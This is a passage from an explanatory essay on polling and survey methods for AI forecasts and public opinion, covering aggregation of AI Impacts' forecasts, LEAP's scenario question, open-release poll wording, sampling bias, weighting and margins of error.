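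Most other ways of combining the answers work poorly on this data. Averaging the years fails because a few people write numbers in the thousands or millions. Many statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to confident answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the odds method gives 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% can force the odds method's result to 0%, and many participants answered 0% or 100%.

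Adamczewski took the median, pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and got these dates:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, all occupations (FAOL) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the middle FAOL date, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

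The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the two questions. When Adamczewski kept them apart, the new method gave 50% dates very close to the old ones. Using the median instead of the mean affects the far end of the curve. With the mean, the FAOL curve stays below 80% until 2843 because some people think full automation is very unlikely. They are a minority, so they have little effect on the median. Neither the mean nor the median is obviously correct. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

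Adamczewski is much more confident that graphs should show how far people disagree. The band around the curve in the original graphs shows how precisely the survey estimates the mean. It is narrow because the survey had so many participants, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole graph. In the pooled results, the median chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of participants gave less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 include one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so few participants gave an answer close to the mean.

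For these reasons Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year, and suggests something like "unlikely (20%) by 2048, but probably (80%) by 2103". This is better than "2073", although it still leaves out the disagreement. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for its later surveys. It has since published the results of the next one, held in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

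### A share mistaken for a probability

Professional forecasters can also confuse a share of people with a probability. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate progress" scenario is in between.

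The Forecasting Research Institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Both the report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the institute's post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented these figures as the chances that experts gave to the scenarios.

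Yarrow (2025), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Yarrow compared the mistake to reading a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning, when such a candidate may be almost certain to win.

We can't infer much from the 23% about how likely panelists think rapid progress is, because two panelists with very different beliefs could both give that answer. One might be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to.

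The same belief can also lead to different answers. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The average share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. The number the panelist should write down depends on how the institute scores the answers, and few people will work that out in the middle of a long survey. One of LEAP's forecasters had described the figure on the forum as a probability, and later took having done so as decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful.

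The institute asked about votes because nobody will be able to measure in 2030 which scenario came true. It can count votes, and so reward panelists for accuracy. A co-author of the report at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that a large panel's judgement can stand in for the truth. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The announcement has the same correction.

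Yarrow's original complaint was different: panelists had no option below "slow". The slow scenario already included large advances, which Yarrow considered enough for AGI or something close to it, so panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option that matched their view. Calling this scenario "slow" might also have nudged all the panelists towards expecting more progress.

The report's author replied that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, that other LEAP questions covered low outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved in 2025. Another commenter, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued from the results that if panelists had found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, they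 would surely have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it. This commenter conceded that an option for progress below all three scenarios might have helped.

The "best match" reply is correct, but it changes what the 28% means. The figure covers stagnation as well as everything in the slow scenario, so nobody can cite it as support for the dishwashing robots. The argument from the results is weaker because, as Yarrow answered, responses to one version of a question can't show how people would have responded to another. AI Impacts, for example, knows that its formats differ by a factor of two only because it tried both.

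On software, the slow scenario looks less overambitious now than it did in 2025. METR's three-hour result of May 2026 was for 80% success, whereas the slow scenario requires success on only about half of eight-hour jobs. But it was still the slowest option, and panelists who doubted in 2025 that AI would progress even that fast should have had a way to say so.

The institute could have avoided both problems by adding a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves, and asking panelists two short questions. The first would be how probable they think each scenario is, which readers wanted to know. The second would be how likely each scenario is to get the most votes in 2030, and the institute could score those answers. Its spring 2026 AGI question, about the chance of a majority, is closer to the second question.

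## Wording a question on open release

The invented poll's other question was "Do you favour open-source release of frontier models?" Two people who say yes may want quite different things, because the question leaves at least six choices to the respondent.

| Choice | Some of the possibilities |
|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Weights only; weights and code; weights, code and training data |
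| Licence | Any use; non-commercial use only; any use except those on a list |
| Which models | The few most capable; all models above some level of ability; every model |
| Safety tests | None; the company's own; independent tests that can block release |
| Who decides | The company; the government; an independent body |
| What happens otherwise | The company runs the model as an online service; only approved researchers get the weights; nobody outside the company uses it |

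The term "open-source" doesn't make clear what is being released or on what terms. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source. OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models under a permissive licence, but not the information behind their design and training. Meta restricts how people may use its models, so the models don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A developer who knows that definition may think the question is about much more than weights. Other people will think of source code, as TIME did in 2024 when it wrote that open-source AI meant companies releasing the "source code" of their models. Code alone wouldn't let most people run a model, because they would first have to train it themselves.

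"Frontier" is hard to apply because some open models are close behind the best closed ones. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its models on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed one, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Someone who opposes releasing "frontier models" for fear of such weapons would presumably want to include that open model, but couldn't say so in their answer.

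Many people's answers will depend on safety tests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that publishing a model's weights has clear benefits, but calls for thorough testing first and opposes release if the model could create weapons of mass destruction. A respondent with that view can't accurately answer a yes-or-no question.

"Favour" is ambiguous too. It could mean that companies should publish their models, or only that the law should let them. A respondent might think that publishing a model is reckless but that banning publication would be worse.

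### The September 2023 poll

The clearest example of a public poll on the question is still AIPI's survey with YouGov, in which 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online from 2 to 6 September. The stated margin of error was ±3.2 points, so sampling error can't explain the 24-point gap.

The press release doesn't include the question. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, quotes the position that 23% took as "we should open source powerful AI models" and notes that voters read brief arguments first. Neither page includes those arguments. Anyone who cites the result should look them up in the full toplines (the file of complete questions and percentages), because an unbalanced pair could have changed many voters' answers.

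AIPI explained in a note that most respondents probably wouldn't know what weights were, so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision". It was right to avoid "weights", but "open source" is also jargon, and a voter who had never heard the term could only guess its meaning from the arguments. "Publish the files, so that anyone can download and run the model" would have been simpler and more precise.

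In *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, a second press release from the same survey, AIPI says its mission includes using public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action". That aim gives AIPI a motive to choose wordings that produce large majorities for regulation.

A later episode suggests that the motive doesn't always have much effect. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. AIPI's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* found 65% in favour and 25% against. After critics attacked its earlier polling on the bill, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Their question included the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters'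 argument that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found 62% in favour and 25% against among 1,018 likely voters.

A drop of three points is within the margin of error, so Ball's involvement made no clear difference. This is some reason not to dismiss AIPI's other results because of its politics. But it isn't evidence that the 2023 question was worded fairly, since that question concerned a different subject and no opponent helped write it.

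### How the alternative changes the answer

AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters recruited from opt-in panels. None of the 35 questions was about open release, but six of them show how much support for an option can depend on what the pollster presents alongside it.

| Option | Alternative | Chose the option | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
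| Ban new data centres in your community | Allow them with no AI-specific regulation | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban new data centres in your community | Allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Allow data centres with AI guardrails | Allow them with no AI-specific regulation | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now | Regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
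| Regulatory guardrails | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% | 14% |

AIPI described the data-centre ban in the same words both times, but support for it fell 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. Support for the ban on more powerful AI, whose description changed by only a few words, fell 42 points.

A voter who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, can consistently choose the ban in one pairing and reject it in the other. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sensibly interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban. A campaigner who reported only that "63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI" would omit that the alternative was no regulation.

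The comparison is imperfect. AIPI listed the ban second when the alternative was no regulation and first when it was guardrails. The order of options can affect answers, though it is unlikely to account for 42 points. The guardrails for data centres also included job protections such as worker retraining, so some voters may have chosen them for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

AIPI's three central questions about guardrails, a ban and no regulation describe what guardrails would prevent but not their possible drawbacks. This contradicts AIPI's statement that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". An option that would stop AI from making bioweapons would probably poll well when respondents see no drawbacks listed.

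Across eight wordings of questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Most voters favored oversight whatever the wording, but opinion on open release was closer in 2023, when 47% were opposed, so a 19-point swing could decide which side has a majority. Supporters of open release could ask voters to choose between publishing models and leaving them under the control of a few large companies. Opponents could ask them to choose between publishing models freely and publishing them only after safety tests. Each side might get a majority for its position from the same voters.

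### Preambles, loaded terms and agreement

The text that introduces a question can influence the answers. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't mention any objections. Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it. A follow-up later that month, which changed some of the questions, found 58% in favour and 23% against, according to AI Impacts' list. Rethink Priorities, a research group, gave people arguments on both sides that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

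The 18-point difference between the highest and lowest results is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the preamble, because the polls drew separate samples and differed in other details. YouGov's polls in June and August found support of 56% and 58%, so the 69% looks like an outlier.

Single words can also bias answers. "Open" sounds generous and "closed" secretive, while "powerful" may suggest danger to one person and usefulness to another. "Bad actors" is more loaded, because nobody is in favour of them. In AIPI's September 2023 survey, 65% gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors and 22% to providing its benefits to everyone. The same voters opposed open-sourcing by a much smaller majority, though both questions were about how widely to share AI.

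In the poll that AIPI wrote with Ball, 54% were more concerned about bad actors and 31% about the concentration of power within big technology companies and closed models. The gap was narrower than in the first poll, which may be because the alternative was stronger, but the second poll covered only California and took place a year later. The phrase "bad actors" also appears in material meant to be neutral. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, gave respondents a briefing on AI's benefits and risks that mentioned "bad actors" who might take down energy grids.

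Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness, haste or lack of a firm view. In June 2026 AIPI asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about keeping AI under control, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. Agreement bias may have raised these figures, which are higher than those for any of AIPI's eight questions on oversight, but an off switch may simply be more popular than a federal review process. One of the statements also combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it.

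Rethink Priorities came closer to a fair comparison in June 2023. It used the same sentence about making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and found that 59% agreed and 58% supported it. Changing the answer labels made almost no difference. That doesn't rule out agreement bias, since someone inclined to say yes could do so under either label.

A better test is to reverse the statement. Suppose a random half of a sample sees "Companies should publish their most capable models", and 50% agree. The other half sees "Companies should not publish their most capable models", and 65% agree. If nobody would agree with both statements, the two figures could add up to at most 100%. They add up to 115%, so apart from sampling error, at least 15% of people would agree with whichever statement they saw.

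Leaving out "not sure" makes opinion look firmer than it is. In September 2023, AIPI reported that 71% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and wanted to err on the side of caution, while 29% worried about too much caution. Those figures add up to 100%, so they don't show how many voters were undecided. On open-sourcing, 47% were opposed, 23% were in favor, and 30% took neither side. If AIPI had made that 30% choose, opposition could have been anywhere from 47% to 77%. At the low end, 53% would have supported open-sourcing. If the undecided had split in the same proportion as everyone else, AIPI would have reported 67% opposition from the same set of opinions.

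### Polls since 2025

No representative poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the public directly whether companies should publish the weights of frontier models, though open models do appear in questions about other things. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked whether to ban exports of powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries, and gave the threat to open-source AI as one argument against a ban. A voter could reject that argument and still favour open release at home.

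Two informal polls came closer to the subject, both with loaded questions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites one by the website YouCongress on whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". Experts were split even on such a ban. In July 2026 CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, ran an online poll with a question loaded the other way. CRI's *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 82.1% of 4,717 self-selected users thought it would harm the whole AI ecosystem to hold back other countries' AI companies, or limit open models, in the name of national security or intellectual property. The question combines two policies, and its wording suggests that the official reasons for them are pretexts.

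Polls on related subjects don't measure opinion on open release, though campaigners may be tempted to fill the gap with them. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies ahead of giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation. An opponent of open release could quote the first result and a supporter the second.

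### A balanced question and a test of it

Here is a version of the invented poll's question that settles most of the six choices:

> Companies that build AI models can keep them on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. They can also publish the files that make a model work, so that anyone can download it, change it and run it. Supporters say publishing lets more people build on AI and makes everyone less dependent on a few large companies. Opponents say people could remove a model's safety features and use it to commit crimes, and that the company could never take the files back. Thinking only of the most capable AI models that exist today, which is closest to your view?
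>
> - The law should let companies publish the files whenever they choose.
> - The law should let companies publish the files only if the model passes safety tests set by the government.
> - The law should not let companies publish the files.
> - Not sure.

The supporters' case resembles the one in an open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, which stresses competition and control over the technology people rely on. Each side gets two arguments of about the same length. The organisers should still follow AIPI and Ball's example and have one supporter and one opponent of open release approve the text.

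Because the question is about the law, someone who thinks publication is unwise but legitimate can choose the first answer. The question doesn't cover licences or training data, which would need separate questions. It also covers only today's models, so the results don't show what respondents think about releasing superintelligence.

AIPI's results suggest that the option with safety tests will win easily. It sounds moderate, and the question doesn't say how strict the tests would be or what they would cost. To find out how much the result depends on offering it, the organisers could assign 2,400 respondents at random to four versions:

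| | No arguments | Arguments from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish freely, or not at all | 600 people | 600 people |
| The same two options, plus publishing after tests | 600 people | 600 people |

Everyone would see the opening explanation and have a "not sure" option. In each group, a random half would see the other options in reverse order. In groups shown arguments, a random half would see the opponents' arguments first.

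The organisers would compare the share of people who choose "The law should not let companies publish the files", since that option's wording never changes. Comparing the 1,200 people in the top row with the 1,200 in the bottom row would show the effect of the safety-test option, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the arguments. For shares near 50%, the 95% margin of error on either difference is about 1.96 × √(0.25/1,200 + 0.25/1,200), or four percentage points. Weighting the sample would make it somewhat larger.

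If 50% choose the ban in the top row and 30% in the bottom row, the organisers should publish both numbers and print the options beside them. If the arguments change the result by only a point or two, the next poll could leave them out to save respondents some reading.

A fifth group of 600 could answer the original question, "Do you favour open-source release of frontier models?", with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as options. The closest comparison is with the 600 people who see two options and no arguments, and the margin of error on that difference is just under six points. If far more people in the fifth group choose "not sure", they probably don't understand the question.

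## Selecting experts and members of the public

Random assignment would make the groups in the wording experiment comparable, but whether those 2,400 people resemble AI researchers or the adult population depends on how the organisers found them. Pollsters can at least check a sample of the public against a census. Nobody keeps a register of AI experts, so a pollster who wants their forecasts must first decide who counts as an expert.

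### Writing to every author

For their 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues counted as an expert anyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which about 1,600 failed. Of the 18,459 people they could reach, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

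The survey took a median of 16 minutes. The team first offered $50 to a trial group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would have no special reason to reply.

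A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that found a median of 26% across 199 surveys, but it would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The UCL survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate, according to Grace.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Suppose 15% of the authors surveyed reply, and 60% of them expect high-level machine intelligence by 2050, compared with 50% of those who don't reply. The figure for all authors is then 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 50% = 51.5%, so the survey's estimate is 8.5 points too high.

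The team compared public information about 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

These gaps affect the forecast only where the groups disagree. Citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave for HLMI, but with only about 55 people in each quarter of the citation range, the comparison would have missed a modest difference. Participants who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of those who gave a date, and would have made up about 46% if they had replied at the average rate. Correcting for this would make the forecast earlier by roughly 7% of 11 years, which is less than one year.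 By comparison, whether people were asked for years or probabilities changed the forecast by 17 years.

### The dispute over bias

The survey's preprint made headlines in January 2024, mostly for its finding that half of the participants put the chance of AI wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers, some of whom AI Impacts had invited to take the survey.

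One complaint was that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both linked to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

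Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey would attract people who get less email or strongly want to be heard, and that they would tend to be more junior. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

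Mitchell was right that senior researchers replied less often, but this seems to have had little effect on the extinction results. Of all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations or more and 56% of those with 10,000 or more. The omission of some conferences is harder to dismiss, because reminders and payments only reach people on the list, and we can't infer from their answers what everyone else thinks. Adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the HLMI forecast, but none of them specialises in ethics.

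Grace answered the critics in an FAQ in October 2025. She writes that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents to reduce bias. Her better argument is that campaigners can't have produced the median of 5% for extinction or something similar by turning out in large numbers. Only 10.3% of participants said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or very little about them gave the same median as all participants.

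This doesn't deal with sceptics who stayed away, as Dietterich did. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median to just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, and most of them probably left because they were busy. Grace notes that visitors could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and that extinction came up only on the third. Still, the 5% median depends more on who stayed than her comparison of subgroups suggests.

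Much of the dispute hardly affects the forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, because sceptics who were asked for probabilities could answer 0%.

### A panel chosen for influence

The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach with LEAP. It looked for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and drew up separate lists for four fields. They included highly cited AI authors, leading economists, contributors to frontier models and research staff at policy institutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives these counts:

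| Field | People on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The table covers 280 of the panel's 339 experts. Many of the rest probably joined because other invitees recommended them, since such recommendations led to 172 invitations. The institute reclassified everyone by their current job, which gave the panel 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It gives the four fields equal weight so that the policy researchers don't dominate.

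LEAP asks more of its members than AI Impacts does. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the institute pays more for accurate forecasts. Not every member keeps responding, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts.

The institute also reported that its respondents differed from the people it had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, under a deliberately broad definition, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. The results barely changed when the institute gave the first group less weight and the second more.

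That is reassuring about effective altruism, because the panel has plenty of members with and without such ties, but less so about the companies. Only 20 panelists work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and giving their answers extra weight can't show whether they think like the colleagues who declined. Those colleagues may know about models that nobody outside the companies has seen.

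Of the 67 superforecasters invited to join the panel, 60 took part. The panel's 1,400 members of the public came mostly from a pool of especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier online studies. The institute weights their responses to match the US population on age, income, education and other traits, but people who enjoy long forecasting exercises may still think about AI differently from other Americans.

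### How beliefs select the experts

A February 2026 survey had a much narrower group of respondents. The organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers, and describe them as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The latest date anyone gave was 2045, two years before AI Impacts' combined forecast for HLMI, though the definitions differ.

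One would expect this narrow range, given how people enter the field. Suppose that 10,000 people know enough about AI to work on its safety, and 20% of them expect AGI within ten years. If 5% of that group and 0.5% of the others choose careers in AI safety, the field will have 100 people who expect AGI within ten years and 40 who don't. A survey that everyone in the field answered would then find that 71% expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of all the people who know enough to work in it.

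The summit added further stages of selection. Its organisers decided whom to invite, and researchers who worry mainly about present harms such as discrimination, many of whom call themselves AI ethicists, were unlikely to attend. Critics also objected that attendees had received memos arguing for particular priorities before answering the survey, though the organisers thought many had completed it before reading the memos. Some of the most popular memos were about people using AI to seize power, so the memos are more likely to have affected answers about where to spend money than answers about dates.

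The 59 may still be right. They may expect AGI soon because they have studied the question harder than most researchers. Grace and colleagues met the same difficulty in their data, where participants who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. More thought may have improved their estimates, or worry may have led them to think more, and it isn't possible to tell which from the survey.

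AI researchers may be selected in a similar way, since someone who expected little progress in the field would probably have chosen another. They also lack some of the knowledge a forecast requires. The date of superintelligence depends on algorithms but also on investment, chip supply, electricity and regulation, and publishing at NeurIPS doesn't train researchers to understand these other factors or to estimate probabilities. Superforecasters are skilled at estimating probabilities, but most of them earned the title in a tournament about world politics, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting when superintelligence will arrive. Economists know more about how businesses adopt technology but usually less about what happens in AI laboratories.

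In LEAP's early results, differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant, which suggests that the choice of profession matters less than one might expect. An organiser should therefore worry more about whether the invitation list selects people for their beliefs. Publishing each group's results separately is also sensible, because a combined "expert" figure depends on how many people the organiser recruits from each group.

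### Reaching the public

Pollsters who want to describe a whole country know who belongs to the population but can't reach everyone in it. A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for a survey panel, usually for small rewards.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability sample. In February and March, the centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned 1,330 US adults from an online panel built by random selection. It questioned 93% of them again in June and July. Questioning the same people twice measures change more precisely. In the August edition, opposition to new local data centres had risen from 49% to 61%. Treating the two surveys as separate samples puts the true rise between 6.9 and 16.6 points. Following the 1,241 people who answered both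 times narrows the range to between 9.0 and 16.1 points.

Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, still polls by telephone. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, its supplier generates random landline and mobile numbers, and live interviewers try each unanswered number at least three times. Quinnipiac says this gives everyone an equal chance of selection, which is a slight overstatement because someone with two phones has more chances than someone with one. But the calls reach people who would never join an online panel. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used these calls, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

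YouGov draws its samples from volunteers who have joined its online panel. For a CBS News poll on AI (2026), it questioned 2,064 adults in May and weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote. The same supplier can provide different kinds of sample. Dynata sells random phone numbers to Quinnipiac, but it also provided some of the volunteers for the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used several opt-in panels.

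Even when pollsters select people at random, most of those selected may not take part. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that 24.9% of households or people approached joined the panel and 29.7% of the members invited completed the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. For a February survey on AI, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 87% among panel members, but only 3% when the calculation includes everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. The 3% is the figure to compare with AI Impacts' 15%. The advantage of a probability panel is that the pollster knows how many people refused and can follow up with them. An opt-in panel has no list of people who might have volunteered, so nobody can calculate its overall response rate.

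Both kinds of poll rely on weighting to correct for unrepresentative samples. Suppose half of a sample has a university degree but only 35% of adults do. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 0.65/0.5 = 1.3. This works if the graduates in the sample resemble other graduates.

People who volunteer for online surveys may well use AI more than others of the same age and education. In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month, 45% had used it a little and 34% had used it a lot. In these groups, 54%, 40% and 29% respectively expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, or 39% of adults overall. If an opt-in sample matched the population on age, race and education but had 5% non-users, 35% light users and 60% heavy users, the same opinions within each group would give an overall figure of 34%. Standard weights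 wouldn't correct this five-point error, because they don't include AI use.

### Working out the margin of error

The margin of error describes how far a result is likely to stray because the pollster questioned a sample and not everyone. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pollsters normally use *p* = 50%, which gives the largest value. For Annenberg's 1,330 respondents:

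1.96 × √(0.25/1,330) = 2.7 percentage points

Annenberg reports 3.5 points, because uneven weights make a sample less precise. The design effect measures the loss. When it comes from weights alone, a common approximation is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the example with graduates this is (0.7² + 1.3²)/2 = 1.09. Annenberg balances several traits at once and has a design effect of 1.68. The margin grows by the square root of that number:

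2.7 × √1.68 = 2.7 × 1.30 = 3.5 percentage points

The sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 (1,330 divided by 1.68). The table does the same calculation in reverse, starting from the published margins of error of several polls, including a general one by The Economist/YouGov (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | Kind of sample | People | Published margin | Equivalent simple random sample |
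|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Probability | 5,119 | ±1.6 | 3,750 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Probability | 1,330 | ±3.5 | 790 |
| CBS News, May | Opt-in | 2,064 | ±2.7 | 1,320 |
| The Economist/YouGov, February | Opt-in | 1,682 | ±3.1 | 1,000 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February | Opt-in | 2,509 | ±2.9 | 1,140 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Opt-in | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 540 |

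The margins of error for opt-in samples look like the others, but they also depend on the assumption that the volunteers, after weighting, are as representative as a random sample. If the volunteers aren't, the margin measures only how much the results would vary among similar groups of volunteers.

Margins of error are much wider for subgroups. Annenberg's first report lists 115 independents, and the same design effect gives them a margin of about ±12 points. A 10-point gap between independents and everyone else could easily be due to chance.

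Even for a perfect random selection, the published figure leaves out several kinds of error:

- **Refusals.** If the 97% missing from Pew's sample differ from the respondents by five points, the result is off by 0.97 × 5, or nearly five points. That is three times the published margin.
- **Gaps in coverage.** A telephone poll can't include people without a phone, and no sample of US adults includes people living elsewhere.
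- **Wording.** Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points when the AI Policy Institute changed the alternative.
- **Careless answers.** AP-NORC threw out 83 interviews from people who skipped at least half of the questions, rushed, or gave the same answer all the way down a grid. The AI Policy Institute adjusted its weights according to whether people had passed attention checks.
- **Decisions made afterwards.** Annenberg's first report has 52% of independents expecting AI's impact to be negative. Its August report has 42%, from the same interviews, after a change in who counted as an independent raised their number from 115 to 162.

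Questioning four times as many people would halve Annenberg's margin of error to about 1.7 points but would not reduce these other errors. An organiser with money to spare might do better to try what Grace suggests for her own survey, which is to offer some invitees much more than the usual payment and see whether the extra respondents this attracts answer differently.

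## Polling a conference, a readership or a social media following

An informal poll costs almost nothing because the organiser doesn't have to search for respondents, but the answers come only from people who happened to see it and chose to respond. On a social media site such as X (formerly Twitter), the organiser usually can't find out who those people were.

### A show of hands

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a meeting held in January 2015. One morning, speakers discussed whether human-level AI would happen "and if so, when". The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including three founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk and several of the best-known academics in AI, as well as economists, lawyers and philosophers.

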